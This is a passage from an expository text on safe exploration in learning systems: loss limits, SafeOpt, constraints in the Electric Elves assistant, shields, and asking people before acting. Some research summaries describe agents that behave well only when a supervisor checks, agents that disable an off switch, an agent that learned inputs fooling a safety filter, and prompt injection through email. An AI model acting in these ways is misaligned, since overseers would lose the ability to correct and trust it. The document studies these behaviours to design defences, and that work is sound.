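Both algorithms limit the total loss, but not how it is distributed among users. Suppose a system makes one decision a day for each of 100 people, and the baseline gives each of them a reward of 0.5. With α at 0.1, the daily total must be at least 45. A new policy that gives 75 people 0.6 and the other 25 nothing totals exactly 45, so it could continue indefinitely. Losses can also be concentrated in time for one person, because after 90 rounds at the baseline reward, the limit allows ten rounds in a row with no reward.

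The algorithms would give the 25 people the baseline again, since that would raise the total, but they can do so only if the recorded features distinguish these people from the other 75. Otherwise the system learns that the policy earns 0.45 on average, slightly less than the baseline, and has no sign that a quarter of its users get nothing.

One reply is to apply the limit to every round instead of to the total. The expected reward of each chosen action must then be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would earn in the same situation, and gains in other rounds don't count. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conservative bandits from problems with hard safety limits of this kind, and cites work on the bandit version by Amani and others from 2019. A limit on every round would protect the 25 people, because an expected reward of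 0 is below the required 0.45. But the system could never try an action that might earn nothing, even after a million baseline rounds.

The limit is easier to meet if it applies to the expected reward before the system makes a random choice. With α at 0.1, the system could try the unknown action with a probability of 10% in every round, because even if that action earns nothing, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. This spreads the risk evenly, which is fairer than letting it fall on the same 25 people, but it doesn't protect the person who gets a bad trial.

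A compromise is to set a separate loss limit for each user while pooling what the system learns. Each person would have nine baseline rounds before a first trial, and an Elves user with fewer than 20 meetings would have at most one trial while the system still treated the action as a possible total loss. One user's gains could not offset another's losses. This seems better for a service with regular users, although new users would have to start with the baseline even if the action had already worked well for people like them.

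### Expanding a set of safe actions

A system can keep to a limit in every trial if it has some information about each action before trying it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that gets this information from similar actions it has already tried. The paper's examples include medical treatments that must stay comfortable for the patient and recommender systems that should not annoy their users.

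Suppose an assistant is learning how long to delay a meeting when someone is late. It measures the share of attendees who find a delay acceptable, and this share must never fall below 0.5. SafeOpt would proceed as follows:

1. **Start from a setting known to be safe.** The office has long used five-minute delays without trouble.
2. **Assume that similar settings have similar results.** Here, the share of satisfied attendees changes by at most 0.05 for each minute added or removed.
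3. **Calculate confidence bounds.** After several trials, the lower bound for a five-minute delay is 0.6.
4. **Expand the safe set.** A two-minute change can lower the share by at most 0.1, so every delay from three to seven minutes is safe.
5. **Choose the next trial.** The algorithm considers the safe settings that might be the best or might help to expand the set, and tries the one it is least certain about. It then returns to step 3.

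If trials at seven minutes give a lower bound of 0.65, the safe set extends to ten minutes. In general, a new setting x′ is safe if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance between x and x′ ≥ h,

where L is the largest possible rate of change and h is the safety threshold.

The confidence bounds come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty for every setting. The uncertainty is small near settings the system has tried and grows with distance from them. The bounds are the estimate plus or minus β times the uncertainty, where β must be large enough for the bounds to hold at all settings and times simultaneously.

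If its assumptions are correct, SafeOpt avoids unsafe settings with high probability and finds the best setting it can safely reach, which may not be the best one overall. If people hate delays of 12 to 15 minutes but are happy with 20, because they can get coffee, SafeOpt never tries 20 minutes. The threshold applies to the true average for a setting, so an individual meeting can still go badly.

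### Quadrotors and spinal cord stimulation

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt, a Bayesian optimisation method, to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often tries settings far from the original because they provide the most information, but on a real aircraft these settings can make the controller unstable. The researchers started with a safe controller that performed poorly and set a minimum performance score. They expected unstable controllers to fall below this score if the test ran long enough. SafeOpt found better settings without a failure in their experiments.

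Researchers have used this approach to choose settings for spinal cord stimulation, a treatment that applies electrical pulses to the spinal cord. Sui and colleagues first applied SafeOpt to this treatment and to film recommendations. The work with patients used a successor, StageOpt, which first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes this clinical use and compares StageOpt with expert physicians. Fiedler and colleagues cite other uses of SafeOpt-type methods in deep brain stimulation and in tuning a particle accelerator.

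These applications all have numerical settings, so the distance between two settings has a clear meaning. An office assistant has some settings like this, such as the length of a delay, but there is no obvious distance between delaying a meeting and cancelling it. Even with numerical settings, a small change can have a large effect. If the group's room booking ends 15 minutes after the latest possible start, a delay of 16 minutes is much worse than one of 14.

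### When the assumptions are wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee requires calculating β from the noise and a bound on the *norm* of the unknown function. The norm is larger for functions that are bigger or vary more sharply. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, usually setting β to a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The quadrotor experiments used 2.

Fiedler and colleagues tested a β of 2. They generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the true function went outside the supposed confidence bounds in 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function with three versions of the bounds.

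| How the researchers set β | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated, with the norm set at 2.5 instead of the true 10 | 1,338 |
| Calculated, with the true norm | 0 |

The calculated bounds allowed failures in 1% of runs, or about 100, so setting the norm too low caused more than 13 times as many failures as the guarantee allowed. The test used one artificial function, so these rates don't apply to other problems, but they are a reason for caution about the quadrotor result. With β fixed at 2, the theory doesn't explain why there were no failures, and another aircraft might have had some.

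Designers can rarely use the true norm outside a simulation. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge, and a very high guess can make the confidence bounds so wide that the safe set stops growing. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) also states that SafeOpt has no formal safety guarantee if the designer simply picks a constant. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that if an algorithm's safety depends on this bound, nobody can currently ensure that it is safe in practice.

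They propose an alternative called LoSBO, which keeps the Gaussian process for choosing useful trials but not for judging safety. A new setting is safe if

measured result − E − L × distance ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If a ten-minute delay scores 0.8 and the error is at most 0.1, its true value is at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5 and L at 0.05 per minute, every delay within four minutes of it is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, and a poor statistical model can only slow the learning down.

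Engineers can often find L and E from physics or detailed simulations, but finding them for people's opinions is much harder. One attendee's yes-or-no answer can differ from the true approval rate by almost 1, so E would have to be about 1 and the safe set could never grow. LoSBO is therefore better suited to tuning a machine than to learning from ratings.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but estimates it from data instead of requiring a guess. It aims to overestimate the norm, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues had objected to a similar approach, estimating L from data, because the system must safely collect the data for the estimate before it can determine which actions are safe.

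Noise can also break the guarantee. Most safe versions of Bayesian optimisation assume that large measurement errors are very rare and that errors are about the same size everywhere. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) simulated errors that had heavy tails, meaning extreme values were more common than usually assumed, and that grew as the setting increased. In the simulation, an algorithm with standard bounds tried unsafe settings.

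The example exaggerates the effect of heavy tails, because the standard algorithm's assumed noise scale was also far too small. It was set to 0.00001, while the true standard deviation was about 0.022 even at a setting of 0.1, more than 2,000 times as large. A mismatch this large could easily make the algorithm fail without any heavy tails.

Tokmak and colleagues' own method draws many random errors from a model of the noise before each trial and uses the largest as a bound. With the parameters they chose and one unknown function, it draws 71 errors before the first trial and 171 before the 200th. It avoided unsafe settings in the heavy-tailed example and across 200 trials on a simulated robot arm. However, with those parameters it guarantees safety with a probability of only 90%, which would be too low for most uses with patients. The method also needs a noise model accurate enough to draw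 from, and getting one is much of the problem.

### Being able to go back

The methods so far judge an action by its reward, but an action with a good immediate reward can still lead to a situation from which the system cannot recover. For example, a rover may drive over safe ground into a crater and then be unable to climb out.

Many guarantees for reinforcement learning exclude this possibility by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that a system can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before exploring very much. Instead of assuming ergodicity, they require the system to explore only with policies that let it recover from any state it visits, with a probability that the designer sets. Among those policies, the system chooses one from which it is likely to learn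 the most.

Before it enters the crater, the rover therefore has to check whether it can get back out. If the slope might be too steep, it explores somewhere else, even if the crater looks interesting. In experiments that included a simulated Martian landscape, Moldovan and Abbeel's method explored better than classical methods, probably because a rover that gets stuck learns nothing more.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this requirement with SafeOpt. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, uses nearby measurements to estimate which steps are safe, and takes a step only if it can also return safely. SafeMDP has similar guarantees to Moldovan and Abbeel's method but needs less computation. It assumes that each action has a known, fixed result, which is more realistic for a rover on firm ground than for an assistant, whose users may reply to the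 same message in different ways.

The requirement is hard to apply to people because the result depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state is only the calendar, Friday could have undone each of its almost 50 delays by restoring the meeting's earlier time, so the method would have allowed them all. If the state includes the time of day or what people remember, the system can never return to an earlier state, so it could do nothing.

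A designer therefore has to list the particular things the system must be able to restore, much like Weld and Etzioni's "restore" instructions. For an office assistant, the list might include a meeting's time, room and attendees. The system could then try moving a meeting only if it can still get the old slot back. If it can't restore something on the list, it can keep to the baseline or ask a person for help.

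## Ruling out actions in advance

A loss limit still lets a system try almost anything once it has built up a large enough budget. The designer can stop the learning algorithm from choosing actions that are too bad to try even once.

### Constraints in Electric Elves

Over several months, the planner that replaced Friday's decision trees made many thousands of decisions about when to act alone, which Scerri and colleagues describe as consistently sensible. But its behaviour depended on the rewards its designers had chosen. *Revisiting Asimov’s First Law* argues that people who deal with agents want safety guarantees that may go beyond what the agent calculates to be the best decision. Pynadath and Tambe therefore added constraints that hold whatever the rewards are.

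Each constraint either forbids or requires something, and applies to either an action or a state. This gives four types, shown here with invented examples:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Never volunteer me for a presentation |
| Forbidden state | My meeting with the division director must never end up cancelled |
| Required action | If I am in my office, ask me before moving a meeting |
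| Required state | Everyone invited must know about a delay before the original start time |

Forbidding a state is more powerful than forbidding an action, because the user doesn't have to know which actions could lead there.

Pynadath and Tambe enforce the constraints by modifying the standard algorithms for computing the best policy for an MDP, and they prove that the modified algorithm is correct. When the constraint forbids a state, a planner can enforce it by working backwards from that state.

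Suppose a meeting with the director starts in five minutes and the user is stuck in traffic. Friday can keep the original time or delay the meeting by 15 minutes. A delayed meeting with everyone there is worth 8 points, a punctual one without the user is worth 5, and a cancelled one is worth 0. After a delay, there is a 2% chance that someone else has taken the room. Friday would then have to search for another, with a 30% chance of finding none and losing the meeting. The planner proceeds as follows:

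1. It marks "meeting cancelled" as unsafe.
2. It removes every action that might lead directly to an unsafe state. In the state "room lost", this removes the only action, which is to search for another room.
3. "Room lost" now has no permitted actions, so the planner marks it as unsafe too.
4. Delaying the meeting might lead to "room lost", so the planner removes that action as well.
5. It plans as usual with the actions that remain, and keeps the original time.

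An ordinary planner would delay the meeting, because the chance of losing it is only 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% and the average result is 7.95 points. The constraint therefore lowers the average result by 2.95 points. A designer who wanted the same decision from a penalty would have to set it above 492 points, and would need to know the 0.6% chance to calculate that threshold.

A required action is easier to enforce, since the planner can remove the alternatives. Constraints can also conflict. If one attendee forbids any change to a meeting's time and another requires Friday to wait for latecomers, there may be no policy that satisfies both, and somebody has to decide which constraint to relax.

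*Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising* also lets users forbid actions in particular situations. As a milder option, they can label a state as desired or undesired without banning it. Users can give this advice before planning starts or when the need comes up, and the system reuses it for later plans.

### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

The result in the meeting example is the same whether the true chance of losing the room is 20% or one in a million. The planner removes every action that has any chance of leading to an unsafe state, so errors in the size of the probabilities don't matter.

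This protection disappears if the designer allows a small risk instead of none. A 1% cap on the probability of losing the meeting permits the delay, because the estimated risk is 0.6%. If the room is actually gone 5% of the time, the true risk is 1.5%, and the planner exceeds the cap without any sign of it in the model.

Even the strict version fails if the model is missing a transition. If the model gives "room lost" a probability of zero, delaying looks completely safe and is worth 8 points, so the planner delays every such meeting. A model built from records can easily have this gap, because a rare loss may not appear in them.

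The planner can also rule out actions that are safe. Suppose a calendar fault deletes a meeting from the records just after Friday has asked its user a question. The planner then treats asking as a possible cause of cancellation and stops asking about any meeting it must protect. If a designer gives every transition a tiny probability to avoid missing any, the planner rules out every action, because each one then seems able to lead to the forbidden state.

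The constraint also depends on what the system can observe. If the director joins a meeting by replying to an email and nobody updates the guest list, the ban doesn't apply to that meeting. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the exact effect of every action. Strict constraints assume less, but the designer still has to know everything that could happen and record the facts that a ban depends on.

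### Shields

A learning system without a model of its environment can't plan this way, but a separate program can check its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) calls such a program a *shield*. The designer writes the constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events. A constraint such as "never delay the same meeting more than twice" would have prevented Friday's series of almost 50 delays.

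Software builds the shield from these conditions and a simplified model of the environment. The model lists what can follow each action, but doesn't need probabilities or rewards. The software assumes the worst possible outcome of every action and works out the situations from which the system can keep to the conditions indefinitely. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes are among those situations. This is much like the backward calculation in the meeting example, with a counter for each meeting's delays included in the state.

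The shield can go before or after the learning algorithm. If it comes before, it gives the algorithm a list of safe actions to choose from. If it comes after, the algorithm chooses from all actions and the shield replaces only unsafe choices. Either way, the constraints hold from the first decision, before the algorithm has learned anything about its users.

In many real settings every action carries some risk, so a strict shield would block everything. A probabilistic shield compares actions instead, and might block any whose chance of staying safe is less than δ times that of the safest action available. Suppose asking the user keeps a meeting safe with probability 0.999, a short delay with 0.99 and a long delay with 0.90. The shield blocks only the long delay if δ is 0.95, but blocks both delays if δ is 0.995.

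This rule always leaves at least one action, but it no longer guarantees any particular level of safety. If the safest action has a 40% chance of disaster, the shield permits it. The result again depends on the estimated probabilities.

### Rechecking the policy after each learning step

A shield checks only an agent's actions, not how its policy changes. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) instead proposes verifying the agent's plan. Each plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the actions that lead between them. A program verifies that the plan has the required properties. Whenever learning changes the plan, the program verifies it again before the agent uses it, and repairs it if the change has broken a property.

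Full verification is slow, and an agent may have to respond quickly. Gordon therefore proved that some kinds of change can never break certain properties, so those properties don't need rechecking. For example, if Friday's plan contains no route to a cancellation, removing an arrow can't create one. But removing an arrow could break a different property, such as "Friday eventually tells the attendees about a delay", if that arrow was the only way to reach the announcement. For changes that might break a property, she developed methods that recheck only what the change could have affected.

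Rechecking finds a bad rule before it affects anyone, even if the situation it covers comes up only once a year. A shield would block the action, but the rule would go unnoticed until the situation arose. However, rechecking requires a policy simple enough to verify, which is realistic for a plan with a few dozen states but much harder for a large neural network. A shield works with either because it doesn't analyse the policy. Both a shield and Gordon's agents need a correct model of their surroundings, so neither method can rule out a harm that nobody has modelled.

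### Limits that the system learns to meet

Some harms are easy to measure but hard to predict. Friday's designers could have counted the minutes colleagues spent waiting, but couldn't have listed in advance which actions would make people wait. For harms like this, a system can learn to keep the average harm under a cap, as in the criterion E[C] ≤ d.

Many algorithms do this with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight λ that adjusts itself. The system maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each batch of experience it updates the weight:

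new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured average cost − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises as long as the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Suppose the limit is 2 minutes of waiting per meeting and the starting policy causes 12. With η at 0.01, λ rises by 0.1 per batch. If the policy changes only when λ reaches 0.5, that takes five batches. With 20 meetings in a batch, colleagues wait 1,000 minutes more than the limit allows before the policy changes. The final policy may then meet the limit exactly, and a report on that policy alone would omit the 1,000 minutes. The penalty can also overshoot, so that waiting time swings above and below the limit several times before it settles.

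*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm designed to keep to the limit throughout training. It changes the policy in small steps, each time estimating how a change would affect reward and cost, then making the most rewarding change that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, the algorithm makes a change that lowers the cost.

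The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the researchers prove a bound on how far one step can exceed the limit:

excess cost ≤ √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits the size of the step, γ discounts later costs, and ε measures how much the new policy's choices can change the expected cost in any one state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but an operator has to find that out by experiment.

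Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) ran such experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. Robots move towards goals or push objects while avoiding hazards, and contact with a hazard counts as a cost. The researchers limited cost to 25 units per 1,000-step episode. Algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier usually ended training close to the limit. Constrained policy optimisation usually stayed above it, which the researchers attribute to errors in its approximations.

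They also recommend measuring the average cost over the whole of training. An agent can stay within the limit on that measure and still do a lot of harm. If it kept exactly to the limit for ten million steps, it would incur 250,000 cost units.

Because the system learns what is costly by incurring the cost, these methods are unsuitable for a harm that must not happen even once.

### How learning algorithms respond to overrides

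When a shield or a supervisor replaces an action, the system goes on to learn from what happens next. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the effect depends on the learning algorithm. They extend the MDP with a function

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the action carried out in state s is a, if the system's policy is π.

In an ordinary MDP, the probability that action a is carried out equals the policy's probability of choosing it. Under a strict shield, it is zero for every blocked action. The function that gives this probability depends on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who checks what the system would do in one situation before letting it act in another.

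Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the highest estimated value among all the actions in the next state, including any the supervisor would block. It therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

Sarsa, another standard method, uses the value of the next action instead of the highest value. When there are overrides, "next action" can mean two things. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the system's own policy, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, so a state where overrides reduce the reward gets a lower value and the system learns to avoid it. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, adapt to overrides most fully, because any way of getting round the supervisor counts as an improvement.

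Other researchers had suggested that algorithms respond differently depending on whether they learn about the policy they are currently following or about another one. This can't be the explanation, because both versions of Sarsa learn about the current policy yet respond differently.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task that the agent could do in simulation or in reality. In simulation, completing the task earned 0 points and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1. In reality, the same choices earned 2 and 3. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the real task and the agent lost 3 points. The environment switched the agent's choice 10% of the time so that the agent experienced both settings.

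| Algorithm | Setting it chose | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

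The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% rule. An honest agent that always completed the task and chose reality would average 1.8. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies performed best by behaving well when the supervisor was checking and exploiting the flaw when it mattered.

The researchers argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are the best choices here despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. This is a good argument if someone looks at the record of blocked actions. Otherwise, users are left with a system that keeps trying the same blocked action.

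Two more tests show that ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa didn't disable the switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

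A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what to record. Q-learning ignores the change if the records contain the action that was carried out, but takes it into account if they contain the action the agent intended, because the change is then part of that action's effects. This works only if the change depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who first runs the policy in a simulation.

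The proofs that Q-learning ignores overrides assume that the system carries out every action in every state infinitely often, which a strict shield prevents. If Friday's shield always blocks a cancellation, the algorithm never gets a result for cancelling, so its estimate for that action stays at its starting value. The system may then propose the cancellation every time. This does no harm while the shield is on, but if a designer removes the shield after training, the released system could cancel the director's meeting on its first day.

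The experiments used small artificial tasks. Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier case in which researchers trained a filter to recognise bad actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it. A shield built from a formal specification doesn't have this weakness, but an agent could still learn to exploit anything missing from the shield's model.

### Harms that nobody listed

The obvious objection to all these methods is that nobody can list every harm. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, agree that designers cannot practically identify every bad side effect in advance. Designers leave details that seem unrelated to the task out of the system's model, and they may not share their users' culture or circumstances. In the paper's example, a robot has to push a box across a room as fast as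 possible. Its model contains everything it needs for the task but doesn't mention that there is a rug on the floor, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

One response is to learn the constraints from people's behaviour. In *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning*, Kuter, Levine and colleagues infer constraints from demonstrations because experts often can't supply complete and correct safety knowledge. Demonstrations can reveal rules that an expert would forget to mention. But if an expert never cancels a director's meeting, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the expert has a rule against it or has just never needed to.

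Another response is to list what the system may change instead of what it may not. Friday, for example, might be allowed to change a meeting's time but not its room or guest list. Leaving something off this list makes the system less useful, whereas leaving something off a list of bans makes it less safe. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a way to do the job without changing any feature of its surroundings that it isn't sure it may change. If there isn't one, it asks the user about the features that matter most. A later version stops the agent if it can't avoid a side effect, which is too strict for many tasks. The method also covers only features in the agent's model, so it can't stop a robot from damaging a rug that the model leaves out.

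Other researchers penalise any departure from a baseline state, so that the agent disturbs as little as possible. This needs no list, but Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that it can penalise good side effects along with bad ones. The method also depends heavily on which baseline the designer chooses and how they measure departures from it.

Their own first method learns about side effects after release. People can approve actions, correct them or signal a penalty, or the agent can explore by itself. The agent generalises from this feedback to similar situations and plans again. Its task still comes first, but the user sets a *slack*, the amount of performance the agent may give up to avoid side effects. If the fastest route for the box takes 20 seconds and the slack is 5 seconds, the agent will take a 24-second route round the rug but not a 200-second one. If every route within 25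 seconds crosses the rug, it takes the one that does the least damage.

The second method changes the agent's surroundings rather than the agent. A person looks at examples of what the agent does and makes small changes, such as moving the rug. This can remove a side effect the agent cannot avoid, and it works even when nobody knows how well the agent can learn. The paper mentions that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. In an office, the equivalent might be a calendar that holds a cancelled slot for an hour before releasing it. If Friday had cancelled the wrong meeting, the user could then have restored it.

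Both methods are for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, because somebody usually has to see the problem before correcting it. They therefore resolve the objection for minor problems such as dirty rugs and badly timed delays. For severe harms, a list of permitted actions is better, even though it makes the system less useful at first.

### Enforced limits for language-model agents

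Language-model agents use software tools to send emails, run commands and edit files, and no one has a complete model of the possible consequences. Their designers can still check each tool call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a triggering event (such as the agent being about to delete a file), a condition to test and a response. The response can be to stop the action, substitute another or ask the user.

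In the researchers' tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all the hazardous actions by simulated household robots. When a language model wrote the rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of the hazardous actions. An incomplete list is therefore still a problem, even when a capable model writes it.

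*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses the danger that a language model reading an email will follow instructions an attacker has hidden in it. In the paper's system, CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, before any outside text comes in. A second model reads the outside text but can't use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a set of rules before every use of a tool. For example, a rule can stop the system from sending a confidential file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

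CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by wording one cleverly. However, it completed 77% of AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules will sometimes block steps that the user wants. The system can then ask the user for approval, but people who get many requests may start to approve them without reading.

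## Asking a person before acting

If an action is too risky to try but too useful to ban, the system can leave the decision to a person. *Transfer of control* means handing a decision from the system to a person, or back. Scerri and colleagues review several earlier rules for when to do this. Under one rule, the system asks a person whenever asking has a better expected result than acting. Under others, it asks when it is very uncertain, when a mistake could cause serious harm, or when it lacks the ability to decide. Under all of these rules, the system hands over the decision once and doesn't reconsider, so none of them covers what to do if the user doesn't reply.

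### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues propose *strategies*, which are planned sequences of handovers and schedule changes. H gives the decision to the user, A gives it to the agent, and D buys time, for example by delaying the meeting. The sequence ends as soon as someone decides. The decision-tree version of Friday, whose five-minute limit caused trouble, used H(5)A, in which the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes, then acts. Under HDHA, the agent would ask, delay the meeting if the user didn't reply, ask again, and act only if there was still no reply.

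Suppose a system loses 100 points for a wrong action, 2 for asking a question and 5 for a delay. The user replies in time with probability 0.6, and the replies are always right.

| Strategy | Expected cost if acting is wrong 20% of the time | Expected cost if acting is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act (A) | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| Ask, then act (HA) | 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10 | 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 |
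| Ask, delay, ask again, then act (HDHA) | 2 + 0.4 × (5 + 2 + 0.4 × 20) = 8 | 2 + 0.4 × (5 + 2 + 0.4 × 2) = 5.12 |

With these losses, asking a question is worthwhile if the risk of error is above about 3.3%, and adding a delay and a second question is worthwhile above about 11.7%. Acting at once therefore has the lowest expected loss at a 2% risk, while the strategy with both questions and the delay has the lowest at 20%.

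With the same numbers, Friday could again delay almost 50 times. At a 20% risk, another delay and a third question would lower the expected loss to 7.2, and a fourth question would lower it to 6.9. Friday would keep delaying as long as the user stayed silent, unless each delay added a larger loss than the last. For example, if the second delay added more than 10 points, acting would have a lower expected loss. Silence may also mean that the user can't reply. If the chance of a reply to the second question is below 35%, even the first delay isn't worthwhile.

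The model also shows how long to wait for an answer. If Friday asks and then acts at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_user − W(t)) dt + P(no reply by T) × (Q_agent − W(T)).

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_user and Q_agent are the expected quality of each one's decision, and W(t) is the cost of leaving the matter open until t. If the two qualities are constant, setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule. Friday should keep waiting as long as the cost of waiting rises, per minute, by less than

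chance of a reply per minute × (Q_user − Q_agent).

If a user has a constant chance of replying and takes five minutes on average, that chance is 0.2 per minute. If the user's decision is worth 20 points more than Friday's, Friday should wait as long as waiting loses fewer than 4 points a minute. If each person in the meeting room loses one point a minute, Friday should wait when three people are there but take over when there are five. Unlike a fixed five-minute limit, this rule also lets Friday wait much longer well before the meeting, when nobody is waiting.

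### The planner in Electric Elves

Friday's designers turned these strategies into a Markov decision process. Its states describe the user's apparent location, the time until the meeting, any reply from the user and any earlier delays. Friday can ask, wait, delay the meeting by different amounts, cancel it, or announce whether the user will attend.

Friday earns points when a meeting starts with the user in the room and loses them for interrupting the user, keeping other people waiting or changing the schedule. The penalty for a delay grows with the number of people invited and the number of earlier delays, which discourages long series of short delays.

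The planner calculates the values of the final states, then works backwards, choosing for each earlier state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later value. The value of a five-minute delay therefore includes the penalty for any further delays it is likely to lead to, and a single 15-minute delay may be better. The resulting policy gives an action for every state, so Friday can act differently if the user sets off for the meeting room before answering a question.

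Scerri and colleagues also tested how the policy changed with the penalties for handing over control and for changing the schedule. The agent made more decisions alone as the penalty for handing over control rose. It also acted alone more often when the penalty for changing the schedule was very low or very high than when it was in between. This may be because a delay with a low penalty is safe enough for the agent to choose by itself, while a high penalty makes delay an impractical way to give the user more time.

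Friday could let the team leader choose a presenter, because the team could give the same person the job week after week even if each agent acted responsibly for its own user. The leader might also have a preference that no agent knew about.

The designers report that the planner handled more than 400 meetings over three months. Of the delayed meetings, the agents usually delayed half or more by themselves. The designers also report that the earlier serious failures didn't happen again.

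This is a good result for a system in daily use, but 400 meetings without a serious failure are too few to rule out rare ones. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or roughly one serious failure a month at that level of use. The figures also don't show how many of the agents' delays were unnecessary.

The planner also couldn't correct sensing errors. Friday sometimes classified users as absent when they were reading, probably because they weren't using the computer. A Markov decision process assumes that the current state is known, so Friday then chose the best action for an absent user.

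### Learning to imitate a human overseer

Friday asked only when its own calculation favoured a question. A stricter approach is for a person to check every action, at least at first. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this with programs learning to play three Atari video games. Their method has three stages:

1. A person watches a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. When the program is about to take a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the program receives a penalty.
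2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it blocks some harmless actions but misses as few dangerous ones as possible.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose an outcome to treat as one in each game. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person could prevent all of these at the last moment, without any skill at the game. A mistake that causes harm only hundreds of frames later would be much harder to catch.

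Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50.

Saunders and colleagues also tried giving the program a large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking it. This reduced catastrophes but never ended them. In Pong, they continued because the program forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. It stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers turned off both its learning and its random choice of actions. A system that keeps learning therefore needs its Blocker permanently.

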